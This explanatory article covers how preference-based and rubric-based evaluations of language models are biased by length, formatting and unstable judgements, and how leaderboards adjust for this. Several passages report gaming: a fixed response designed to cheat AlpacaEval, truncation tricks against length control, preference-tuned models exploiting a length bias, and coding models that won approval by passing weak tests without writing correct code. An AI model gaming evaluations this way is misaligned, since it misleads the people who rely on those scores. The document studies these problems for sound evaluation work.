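A dataset may still contain shortcuts even if a partial-input baseline fails. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, although a person would learn almost nothing from that noun. Similarly, judges might favour whichever response repeats more words from the prompt, and a classifier that sees only the responses could not detect this.

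### Changing the style and keeping the content

The evaluator has a person or a language model rewrite responses in another style, such as with lists or in a more confident tone, and then has the judges compare the same pairs again. If the losing response wins once it has bold text, the verdict depended on style. According to *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a reversal is fair only if the rewritten responses keep their content and people still prefer the same one.

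The second condition is easy to violate. In one of that paper's tests, the researchers added a note to the better answer warning that it might be harmful or misleading. A reader could reasonably trust such an answer less, so a reward model that scored it lower was not clearly wrong. In another test, GPT-4o kept replacing the most influential words until the reward model's preference changed. This shows that rewording can reverse a preference, but not how often ordinary rewording would do so.

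The number of reversals means little without a baseline, because some judges give different verdicts when they see the same pair twice. If 15% of verdicts change on a repeat and 18% change after the rewrite, style has probably had little effect. The direction of the reversals also matters, because a taste for lists should move verdicts mostly towards the response with the list, while noise should move them both ways.

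Rewriting also tends to change more than the evaluator asked for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make the reviews begin with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as if the reward model disliked opening vowels.

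Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o changed the corrected review to begin with a vowel again, and its reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, that opening vowels make no difference, because neither has typos. If $y'$ is the rewrite without a feature and $y''$ is the second rewrite, which restores it, the estimated effect of the feature is the average of

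$$r(x,y'') - r(x,y')$$

The method assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions, and that these change the reward by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. It would fail if GPT-4o added jargon when lengthening a response and left the jargon out when shortening one, as may have happened in Bharadwaj and colleagues' double rewrites.

On several leading reward models of 2024, the double rewrite gave much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of longer and shorter responses did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the reported bias towards length may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons.

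### Inserting a response to a different prompt

The last check takes a fluent response to one prompt and places it among the responses to another. The evaluator only has to shuffle existing responses, not write new ones. Each response keeps its length, tone and grammar, so the only change is how well it answers the prompt. If judges rate each response once with its own prompt and once with another, the average fall in score measures how much they care whether a response fits its prompt. Mao and colleagues tested a reward model in the same way, by swapping prompts.

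Hosking and colleagues found that annotators rated such responses below the other response in the pair more than 97% of the time. By contrast, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a single fixed response, irrelevant to every prompt, achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on the automatic benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0. The researchers had designed the response to cheat, so the result shows how vulnerable the benchmark was to manipulation, not how it treated ordinary responses.

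An evaluation that fails this check has a serious problem. Passing is only mildly reassuring, because the evaluation may still favor, for example, the longer of two relevant responses. The check is harder to pass if the inserted response was written for a very similar prompt, such as one asking for a notice about a different library's closure.

### When a high blind correlation is harmless

A high blind correlation doesn't prove that judges are ignoring the input. In this invented example, five models summarise 200 notices like the one about the library. One group of judges sees the notices and rates the summaries from 1 to 5, and a separate group rates the same summaries without seeing the notices.

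| Model | Blind score | Normal score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| C | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| D | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| E | 4.0 | 4.1 |

The correlation is 0.99. The judges may be rewarding smooth prose and barely looking at the notice. Or E may write more fluently than A and also make fewer mistakes, in which case judges who scored only accuracy would produce much the same ranking.

To test whether the judges read the notices, the evaluator pairs A's summary of the correct notice with E's summary of another library's closure. E normally beats A in 90% of comparisons, and if the judges went by prose alone, its mismatched summary should win about as often. If it wins only 4%, the judges must be reading the notices at least closely enough to spot the wrong library.

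They might still overlook details, so the evaluator next changes only the reopening date in E's summaries. The blind judges can't detect the error, and their average stays at 4.0. If the normal judges' average falls from 4.1 to 2.7, they are checking dates, and E's high score depends on getting them right. If it falls only to 4.0, a mistake that would send borrowers to a closed library has barely lowered E's score, and prose becomes the likelier explanation for its lead.

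Judges who check dates can still prefer smooth prose. To measure this preference, the evaluator could rewrite A's summaries in E's style without changing the facts, rewrite the results back into A's style, and compare the scores of the two versions. If the versions in E's style score 0.3 points higher, style accounts for roughly 0.3 of the 1.6 points between A and E.

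## Subtracting length and style from preference scores

When judges favour long or heavily formatted responses, evaluators can still use their verdicts. They usually fit a regression to estimate how much length and formatting changed the chance of winning, then use it to predict the scores if the responses had the same length and formatting. AlpacaEval and Arena both adjust their scores this way.

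### How the adjustment works

The regression adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for each surface feature on the evaluator's list. If length is the only one, the chance that model B beats model A is

$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = \sigma(\beta_B - \beta_A + \gamma z)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths, $z$ measures how much longer B's response is, and $\gamma$ is how strongly length affects the judges' choices. The evaluator fits $\beta_A$, $\beta_B$ and $\gamma$ to the recorded choices, then sets $z$ to zero and reports the predicted preference for responses of equal length.

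Suppose A and B respond to 1,000 prompts, and B's response is always either twice as long as A's or the same length:

| B's response | Comparisons | B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as long | 800 | 496 (62%) |
| Same length | 200 | 90 (45%) |

B wins 586 comparisons, a raw win rate of 58.6%. When the lengths are equal, $z$ is zero, so the log-odds of B winning (−0.20) are the difference in strength. In the other comparisons the log-odds are 0.49, so the extra length must account for 0.69. Arena divides the difference in length by the two responses' total length, which makes $z$ one third for a response twice as long. Dividing 0.69 by one third gives a $\gamma$ of 2.07. With $z$ set to zero in every comparison, B's adjusted win rate is 45%. On Arena's scale, B goes from 60 points ahead of A to 35 points behind.

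Here the regression only picks out the second row of the table. It is more useful on real responses, which rarely have the same length, because it can use all the comparisons. To do so, it must assume that the effect of length follows the formula.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval has a fixed set of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo responds to each one to provide a baseline, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the evaluated model's response is better. The average of these probabilities is the raw win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what it would be if the model's responses had been as long as the baseline's. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, they predict the judge's preference with

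$$\sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,d_x\right)$$

The first two symbols are the models' strengths. $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of the two responses, and $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference. The tanh function rises steeply at first and then levels off, which limits how much a response can gain from being longer. The last term accounts for instructions that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline. In that term, $d_x$ is the instruction's difficulty, and the $\psi$ terms are how strongly difficulty affects each model.

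Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties once, from all the models together. They then fit the remaining numbers separately for each model, so that a new entry on the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores. To get the adjusted win rate, they drop the length term and average over the instructions:

$$100 \times \frac{1}{805} \sum_x \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,d_x\big)$$

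To see how easily a developer could manipulate the score, they told models to be either concise or as detailed as possible. These are the win rates for two of them:

| | Concise | No instruction | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, adjusted | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

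On the raw score, GPT-4 Turbo could beat its own ordinary responses 64% of the time just by adding detail. The adjustment removed nearly all of that advantage. It worked less well for Claude 2.1, but some of the remaining difference may reflect quality. A very concise response can leave out something useful.

The adjustment also changed the ranking. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose responses were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose from a win rate of 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. The biggest falls were among open models tuned on preferences. Snorkel's version of Mistral, which used best-of-16 selection, wrote longer responses than the baseline and dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues say this fits the hypothesis that such models had exploited the benchmark's bias towards length.

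A developer could also exploit the correction by having a model cut its response to a few characters whenever it would probably lose. Because the losses would then coincide with short responses, the regression would attribute them to length and predict many more wins at equal length. Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's responses and got a raw win rate of 3.7% but an adjusted rate of 25.9%. They therefore added a penalty for large length weights, which cut the adjusted rate to 12.2% and hardly affected ordinary entries. More generally, a regression can attribute to length the effect of anything that correlates with it.

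### Arena's style control

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced Arena's version in August 2024. This version covers four features: the response's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, it divides the difference between the two responses by their total, so a 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between responses of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 between responses of 20 and 40. It then rescales the values so that one unit is a standard deviation, and fits one weight per feature for all models and prompts.

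| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A length advantage of one standard deviation raised the odds of winning by 28%, or about 43 points on Arena's scale. The same advantage in lists added about 5 points. But the weight on lists more than triples when the regression leaves out length, because responses with lists tend to be longer. Since the regression divides a shared effect between the two features, the weights don't separately measure how much voters like each one.

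Several well-known models moved a long way:

| Model | Raw rank | Length removed | Formatting removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Two small models that had tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell well behind it. Many users had expected this, and LMSYS opened its announcement by asking why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low.

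Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *RSI Arena* that Arena's leaderboard has shown style-controlled scores by default since May 2025. They used the same method in an experiment where AI agents trained chat models and people voted on the results. On raw votes, NVIDIA's own tuned version of the same base model led the best agent-trained model by 1,182 points to 1,161, an expected win rate of 53%. With style control, the scores were 1,095 and 1,094. The original lead could easily have been chance, since there were only 795 votes across all the models.

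Other leaderboards have adopted similar methods. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that also adjusts for how long a response takes to load. The French government's arena, compar:IA, adjusts for length and formatting by default. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent report in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) that in July 2026, applying these adjustments moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

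### Checking one preference score against another

Dubois and colleagues' main evidence that their adjustment improved AlpacaEval is that it raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Across the 38 models compared, the gain fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.07$).

The larger problem is that Arena's ranking is also a preference score. Dubois and colleagues used it before Arena introduced style control, and the 2024 weights show that Arena's voters also favoured longer responses. Closer agreement with Arena therefore suggests that GPT-4 Turbo overvalued length more than the voters did and that the adjustment brought its verdicts closer to theirs, but it can't show that the adjusted score is closer to task quality. If GPT-4 Turbo and the voters both favour confident prose, correcting AlpacaEval for this would lower its correlation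 with Arena, even though the score would measure task quality better. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and accept that it probably has its own biases.

Zilinskas and colleagues ran a less circular check. They adjusted the results of about 127,000 French votes and compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use preferences, including tests of science, mathematics and coding. The broadest was an index of capabilities from the research group Epoch AI. Across 38 models, its correlation with the ranking was 0.72 before adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after also adjusting for length and several features of the language. Adjusting for formatting lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven benchmarks, but raised its correlation with all four of the Arena rankings they also checked.

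All of these changes were small enough to be chance, but the adjustment would have appeared to help slightly when validated against Arena and to hurt slightly when validated against the benchmarks. The benchmarks are also an imperfect standard, since most people don't ask chat assistants research-level mathematics questions. They couldn't be used to test the largest moves on compar:IA, because the capability index had no matching results for GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium. The main reason to accept GPT-5.3's jump to first place is therefore a prior belief that it was the best model.

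Model judges can also agree with voters but agree poorly with other measures. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) reports that model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

### What the regression misses and what it wrongly removes

The regression adjusts only for the features it includes. After newer models began to sound more emotional, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* tried adding emoji count and how positive or negative a response sounds. Arena's original four features also omit confident tone, which led Hosking and colleagues' annotators to miss factual errors.

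A model's adjusted rank can depend heavily on which features the adjustment includes, and including more doesn't guarantee a better ranking. In the French votes, responses with more varied vocabulary had higher odds of winning (17% per standard deviation, against 11% for bold text). OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell 19 places when Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted only for formatting, and 48 when they added length and language. With the longer list of features, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places.

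In Arena's formula, each feature also has the same effect on every prompt, which is unrealistic. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted prompts by task with a rough keyword search and estimated the effects separately. Code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13% per standard deviation on coding prompts but lowered them by 6% on writing prompts. Across all prompts, these effects largely cancelled out, leaving about 1%. An adjustment based on this average would leave the advantage in coding and the penalty in writing almost unchanged.

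Bold text raised a response's odds of winning by 30% when people voted after a single exchange, but by only 7% when they voted after several. People chose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may have differed in other ways, but a single weight for bold text would still be wrong for both. Style also affected votes differently for models that search the web, so in August 2025 Arena returned the leaderboard for those models to the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula.

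Weights may not carry over between groups of voters either. Huang and colleagues fitted their own weights and got 0.29 for lists in one round of voting and 0.22 in another, compared with 0.03 in Arena's 2024 data. Their estimates are imprecise, but both 95% intervals were entirely above Arena's figure.

The hardest problem is that better responses sometimes need more words. In the earlier example, suppose the 800 prompts where B's response was longer all called for a detailed explanation, and only B gave one. The table of wins would be the same, so the regression would again produce an adjusted win rate of 45%, even though B was better on most of the prompts. In a similar example from LMSYS, a model solves a reasoning problem by writing out its steps, which makes the response longer and more likely to be correct.

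The adjustment subtracts the average effect of length, so it doesn't remove every benefit of a longer response. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, one agent received the votes on its model's responses and trained the model for three more days. The median response grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the model's adjusted score rose from 207 points behind NVIDIA's model to 35 behind. The original responses were probably too short to be much use, so adding content helped more than the average effect of length.

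Yang and colleagues' study of descriptions of emotions in videos shows how an adjustment can go too far. They trained a reward model whose score could not correlate with a description's length or with how often the description's generator won. The model predicted people's choices no better than guessing. The choices may have contained little information beyond style. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some generators may have won often because they were more accurate, in which case the adjustment also removed information about accuracy.

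### The case for and against removing taste

Even if the adjustment were perfect, people would still disagree about what it should remove. On one view, clarity and layout are part of what makes a response good, and votes are valuable because they record this. A response with headings can be easier to use than the same words in one long paragraph. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies, which found that headings, emphasis and similar cues improved people's memory and understanding of teaching materials, on average. If stronger models also organise their responses better, removing the effect of formatting removes part of their strength.

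This view fits leaderboards that set out to measure preferences. Termignon and colleagues describe compar:IA's ranking in those terms, so it is slightly odd that the site now removes the effects of length and formatting from scores by default. If people really prefer responses with headings, an adjusted ranking no longer reflects their preferences.

The opposing view is that a comparison meant to measure how well models do a task should not depend on presentation, since a user who wants shorter responses or no bold text can ask for them. Dubois and colleagues use this argument, pointing out that people usually want to compare models, not the instructions they were given. Presentation may also be irrelevant to the task. If a company uses a model to extract dates from contracts and passes them to another program, nobody will see the headings. Because developers try to climb leaderboards, rewarding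 conspicuous formatting also encourages more of it, whether or not it helps anyone.

Adjusting scores is easier to justify for model judges than for people. Most of the judges that Soumik tested chose markdown more often than two human annotators did. A model judge is usually a substitute for human judges, so its developer can reasonably remove any taste that people don't share. Human votes have no such standard to match, so adjusting them requires deciding what counts as quality.

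For human votes, the choice between the raw and adjusted rankings depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone choosing an assistant to chat with can reasonably use the raw ranking, since they will see the responses as the model writes them. Someone choosing a model for a task where presentation doesn't matter has more reason to use the adjusted ranking, though neither measures performance on that task directly. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both and describing the adjustment as a choice instead of a correction that reveals the true order. They also want arenas to randomly vary the formatting of identical content, which would show how much formatting itself changes votes. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such trials.

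### When a choice records no stable preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some of people's choices don't express anything they want, though both sides of this dispute assume they do. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which many people answered almost at random when researchers repeated the same political questions months later. People may answer to be cooperative, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever they happen to notice.

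Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' judgements into four kinds:

- non-attitudes, where the annotator has no preference at all
- constructed preferences, which the annotator forms during the task and which change with the context
- measurement artifacts, such as a rating from someone who misread the task
- genuine preferences

One proposal is to test whether preferences are genuine by repeating a question, rewording it or reversing the order of the options. These tests can miss that two annotators understand "helpful" differently, because each can be perfectly consistent.

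The researchers first looked in PRISM for people who had scored nearly the same response to nearly the same prompt more than once. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of 683 such pairs. In 44 of these cases the prompt, response and model were identical, and the researchers judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. The researchers selected these 44 cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the share of non-attitudes among them can't be generalized to all annotations.

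They then looked at PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning but different wording, and 17% of the time a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The wording was technical, though, so the difference might come from knowing too little about reactors to recognise that the requests were equivalent, rather than from a lack of values.

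When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators had rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did, so the inconsistency wasn't random noise that cancelled out.

It is less clear that the remaining annotators' verdicts were more genuine. A person who rates nearly everything as extremely harmful will show little inconsistency, so filtering for consistency may partly select strict people. Ghafouri and colleagues say that people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation but doesn't address whether filtering favors strict annotators. They leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

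The results also may not apply equally to leaderboards, because both datasets contain scores out of 100, which are more affected than side-by-side choices when a person's standards shift. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

Random votes would do limited damage to a ranking. If a fifth of voters chose at random, a model that the others preferred 70% of the time would still win 66% of votes, so the order would stay the same. But voters with no opinion about the content may choose whichever response looks better, which would increase the advantage of longer, more heavily formatted responses.

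## Designing evaluations that measure a stated quality

An evaluator can also limit the influence of taste from the start by using the kind of targeted evaluation that Liu and colleagues recommended. Designing one takes six decisions, which are easiest to make in this order: which quality to measure, what to check responses against, how to divide the check into small judgements, who should make those judgements, how to treat response length, and how many prompts to use.

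### The quality and its anchor

Judges can interpret a named quality differently. If they are asked "Does the summary tell borrowers what they need to know?", two judges could disagree about what borrowers need. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026), experts scored business ideas on six named qualities. For ideas about language processing, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.48 on market size but −0.23, worse than chance, on whether anyone needed the product. The experts may have imagined different users.

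Judges therefore need something fixed to check a response against. A source document works well for accuracy, because judges can look for each claim in it. A reference response helps them decide which facts matter. A rubric allows for many different good answers, and a program can check things like word limits or whether code runs.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested how much a marking scheme or official answer helps model judges. Six inexpensive models marked answers to open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. On twelve of the questions, Lin removed parts of the marking scheme and measured reliability as the share of the variation in marks that came from differences between answers rather than between judges. Reliability was 0.88 with the full scheme and 0.89 with only the official answer. With neither, it fell to 0.63, and marks rose by 7 points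 out of 100.

When given the marking scheme, more expensive judges did no better than cheap ones. No people graded the answers, so the experiment tests the judges' consistency more than their correctness. But the judges gave blank sheets zero every time and official answers 99% on average, so their scores reflected at least some real differences in quality. Exam questions with an official answer are also easier to grade than questions without one.

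### Atomic content units

Liu and colleagues built RoSE with a protocol that makes each of these decisions explicit. The quality is salience, and the anchor is a reference summary.

The researchers first split each reference into atomic content units. For each sentence, they wrote a unit for the main fact, then one for every other fact, repeating only as much of the sentence as each unit needed to make sense. In the football story, one collision yields separate units for David Ospina hitting Oscar, Ospina playing for Arsenal, Ospina being a goalkeeper, and the clash happening in the penalty area. Writing the units took two to five minutes per reference and had to be done only once, because the same units can be used to score any system tested later.

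Annotators then mark whether each unit is present in a system's summary. They see the reference for context but not the article. The task requires careful reading but no expertise, so Liu and colleagues hired crowd workers who had passed a qualification test.

If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of units and $\mathcal{A}_s$ the units found in summary $s$, the score is the share found, known as recall:

$$f = \frac{|\mathcal{A}_s|}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

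Copying out the whole article would score close to 1. The normalised score therefore multiplies recall by a penalty for being longer than the reference $r$:

$$\tilde f = \exp\left(\min\left(0,\ \frac{1 - |s|/|r|}{\alpha}\right)\right) f$$

Here $|s|$ and $|r|$ are lengths in words. The minimum stops a summary from earning a bonus for being shorter than the reference, and a smaller $\alpha$ makes the penalty harsher. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with Krippendorff's alpha.)

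Suppose the reference has 50 words and ten units. An 80-word summary contains six of the units, and a 50-word summary contains five. With $\alpha = 1$, the longer summary's penalty is $e^{-0.6}$, or about 0.55, so its score falls from 0.60 to 0.33, while the shorter summary's score stays at 0.50.

Liu and colleagues chose a different $\alpha$ for each dataset, whichever value removed the correlation between score and length. Applied to the same two summaries, their values disagree about which is better:

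| $\alpha$ | 80 words, 6 of 10 units | 50 words, 5 of 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (chat dialogues) | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 2 (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 5 (XSum) | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| No penalty | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The longer summary wins whenever $\alpha$ is above about 3.3.

The choice of $\alpha$ matters for real systems. In *QAPyramid*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) scored ten systems on 50 of the CNN/DailyMail articles with a similar protocol. GPT-4's summaries covered more of the reference than BART's (0.55 against 0.51) but were about 50% longer, and GPT-4 scored lower after the length penalty (0.46 against 0.48). Reporting coverage and length as two numbers, or giving every system the same word limit, is clearer. Liu and colleagues recommend treating length as a separate aspect of quality.

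Zhang, Wan and colleagues also criticise the units. Liu and colleagues concede that a practical definition of an atomic fact may be impossible, so different writers will split a sentence differently. Units are scored all or nothing. If a unit in the reference is that a British firm developed a vaccine, a summary that mentions the vaccine's development but not the firm gets no credit for that unit.

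Zhang, Wan and colleagues replace content units with short questions and answers about each verb, such as who developed something and what they developed. This gave 17 items per reference, compared with 11 for Liu and colleagues. For 21% of verbs, a summary contained only some of the items, so partial credit often mattered. Annotators agreed about as well as they had on content units (alpha of 0.74), and crowd workers could write the items.

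### Letting models do the matching

Automatic scoring also works better when it is split into small judgements. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate from 1 to 5 how much of the reference a summary covered, its ratings of individual CNN/DailyMail summaries had a rank correlation of only 0.27 with the human unit scores. Counting shared words gave 0.47. *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Automatic Reference-Based Summarization Evaluation* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) then used one model to write the units and a second, much smaller than GPT-4, to check each summary for them, which raised the correlation to 0.56. The correlation was 0.65 when people wrote the units.

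The comparison isn't entirely fair to GPT-4, since the smaller models had trained on RoSE's labels. But it suggests that an evaluator with a limited budget should pay people to write the units and let a model do the matching. Lin's experiment supports the same conclusion, because the official answers accounted for most of the effect there.

### How many documents to use

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real difference. Liu and colleagues estimated it by repeatedly drawing random sets of documents from their data, testing whether two systems differed significantly on each set, and counting how often they did. They grouped pairs of systems by the gap in their ROUGE-1 (word-overlap) scores.

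For systems 1 to 2 points apart, statistical power was about 0.2 with 100 documents and 0.5 with 500. Samples of 50 to 100 documents, which were typical at the time, reached the usual target of 0.8 only when the gap was above 5 points. The researchers also surveyed 55 summarization papers from 2022, and none of the 39 that included a human evaluation reported a power analysis.

A standard approximation shows how many documents the closer pairs would need. To detect an average difference $\delta$ between two systems 80% of the time, at the 5% significance level, the number of documents is

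$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference from one document to the next. Power of 0.5 means that $\delta$ is 1.96 standard errors, and power of 0.8 requires 2.80. The sample must therefore grow by the square of 2.80/1.96, from 500 documents to about 1,000. Halving the difference quadruples the sample.

An evaluation can have high statistical power without being valid, because a taste that most annotators share is easy to detect. In RoSE, scoring by content units had more power than rating similarity to the reference, but ratings from annotators who had not seen the reference had more power than either.

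### Checklists and rubrics for general assistants

One reference answer is rarely enough to evaluate a chat assistant, because a request for advice has many good answers. A per-prompt checklist instead lists yes-or-no questions about what the response to that prompt should do. Judges can answer these consistently. In *TRACE Bench* (2026), which tests role-play, seven people checked 600 items, and a model judge matched their majority on 93%. Agreement among the people, corrected for chance, was 0.73 out of 1.

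It is less clear that checklists improve a model judge's overall verdict. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways and gave them to eight judges. When the judges compared two responses, using checklists only for the pairs they found hard made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of checklist method and judge. Selective use made no statistically significant difference in any combination when the judges scored single responses from 1 to 5.

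That second result is partly due to the experts' scores themselves. Three experts gave the 1-to-5 scores, which correlated between experts at only 0.35 on the easier prompts and 0.52 on the harder ones. A checklist can hardly improve a judge's match with such inconsistent scores. Furuhashi and colleagues also found that many checklist items that didn't track the experts' scores resembled items written by people, so the experts may have ignored criteria they would have endorsed if asked.

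Expert rubrics also assign a weight to each criterion. The best known is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces some criteria for a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. A response gains 9 points for direct instructions on relieving the strain and improving posture, gains 6 for suggesting less texting and more calls, and loses 5 for failing to say which symptoms need professional help. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available. If these were the only criteria, a response that gave the instructions and listed the symptoms but didn't suggest less texting and more calls would score 9/15, or 60%. If it also left out the symptoms, it would score 4/15, or 27%.

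Physicians often disagree about whether a response meets such criteria. *MeditronFO* (2026) measures agreement on 29,511 test judgements from HealthBench, using criteria that apply to many conversations. It reports macro-F1, which averages accuracy-like scores for met and unmet criteria. A score of 1 is perfect, and guessing scores about 0.5. Physicians scored 0.67 when compared with each other, and the open model Gemma 4 31B scored 0.70 when compared with them. The model was therefore about as reliable a judge as a physician, but neither was very reliable.

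More specific criteria seem to help. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, had physicians write a separate rubric for each of 365 laboratory reports. Each criterion described one behaviour, and no medical claim could earn points twice. On 1,296 judgements, individual physicians scored 0.90 for agreement with their colleagues, and the model judge scored 0.93 for agreement with the majority of three physicians. Agreement was lowest, for both physicians and the model judge, on whether a response had applied a guideline correctly to the patient. All the responses came from one model, so agreement could differ on other models' responses.

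Scores from different model judges aren't interchangeable. In *MeditronFO*, Gemma scored the same model 6.9 points higher on HealthBench than OpenAI's judge had, and 11.6 points higher on the benchmark's hard subset. A table that mixes published scores with scores from an evaluator's own judge could therefore rank models in the wrong order.

### Executable checks and separate questions for style

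A program can check some instructions, such as a 50-word limit on a summary or a list of required columns in a table. The check gives the same result every time, so experts can only dispute whether it captures the instruction. *ExecRubrics* (2026) argues that most rubrics still depend on a person or model to interpret plain-language items, and proposes rubrics that run as code. But weak checks are easy to satisfy. Wen and colleagues rewarded coding models for passing two simple tests, and the models won more approval without writing more correct programs.

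Evaluations should ask about style separately, so that judges who like the prose can record that outside the content score. The wording of each question matters a lot for model judges. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) tested model judges on chatbot replies that people had rated separately for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Replacing a short rubric with the annotators' full guideline raised one judge's agreement with people on toxicity from −0.40 to 0.76. On the other two qualities, the guideline raised agreement for some judges and lowered it for others.

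Another judge partly reversed the scale, on which 5 meant harmless. Flipping its scores raised agreement from −0.54 to 0.39. An evaluator could catch this in minutes by running the judge on a few replies whose correct scores are obvious.

Even with a clear question, models can be poor judges of style. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave judges a sample of someone's writing and tested whether they could pick which of two other texts was closer in style. GPT-4.1 was right 81% of the time when different people had written the two texts, but only 68% of the time when a model had written both, one of them after seeing the person's work. A simple count of overlapping phrases was right 63% of the time on the model-written texts, which was not significantly worse. Some of the errors on those texts may have occurred because the writing model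 failed to imitate the person's style.

### Longer responses collect more points

Most rubric criteria reward a response for containing something, so a longer response has more chances to score. Zhao and colleagues told two models to be concise or detailed and found that scores rose by 5.8 points out of 100 for each additional 1,000 characters. Some of the extra points were presumably for extra content.

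HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor built from clinicians' conversations, handles this with a fixed deduction. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula for a response of $\ell$ characters with a raw score $s$ between 0 and 1:

$$s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

The constant $c$ is $2.94 \times 10^{-5}$ for HealthBench Professional, or about 3 points out of 100 per 1,000 characters. The report uses a larger value, about 8 points per 1,000 characters, for the hard subset of the original HealthBench. On that subset, KMed-31B's responses averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700. After the adjustment for length, KMed-31B scored 25 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41. The average lengths imply unadjusted scores of about 42 for KMed-31B and 39 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

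The correction turns a 3-point lead into a 16-point deficit, so it needs to be right, but it penalizes necessary detail at the same rate as padding. Taken literally, the formula also gives 15.7 points on the hard subset to a blank response with a raw score of zero.

Not every rubric has this problem. In *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), which scores image captions, length had almost no correlation with the score for one model (−0.08) and a weak one for another (0.17). An evaluator can measure the effect of length as Zhao and colleagues did, by asking the same model for short and long responses. If the effect is large, the cleanest fix is to put a word limit in the prompt and have a program enforce it. Length is then part of the task, so its effect doesn't have to be estimated afterwards.

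### Rubric writers' tastes and poor references

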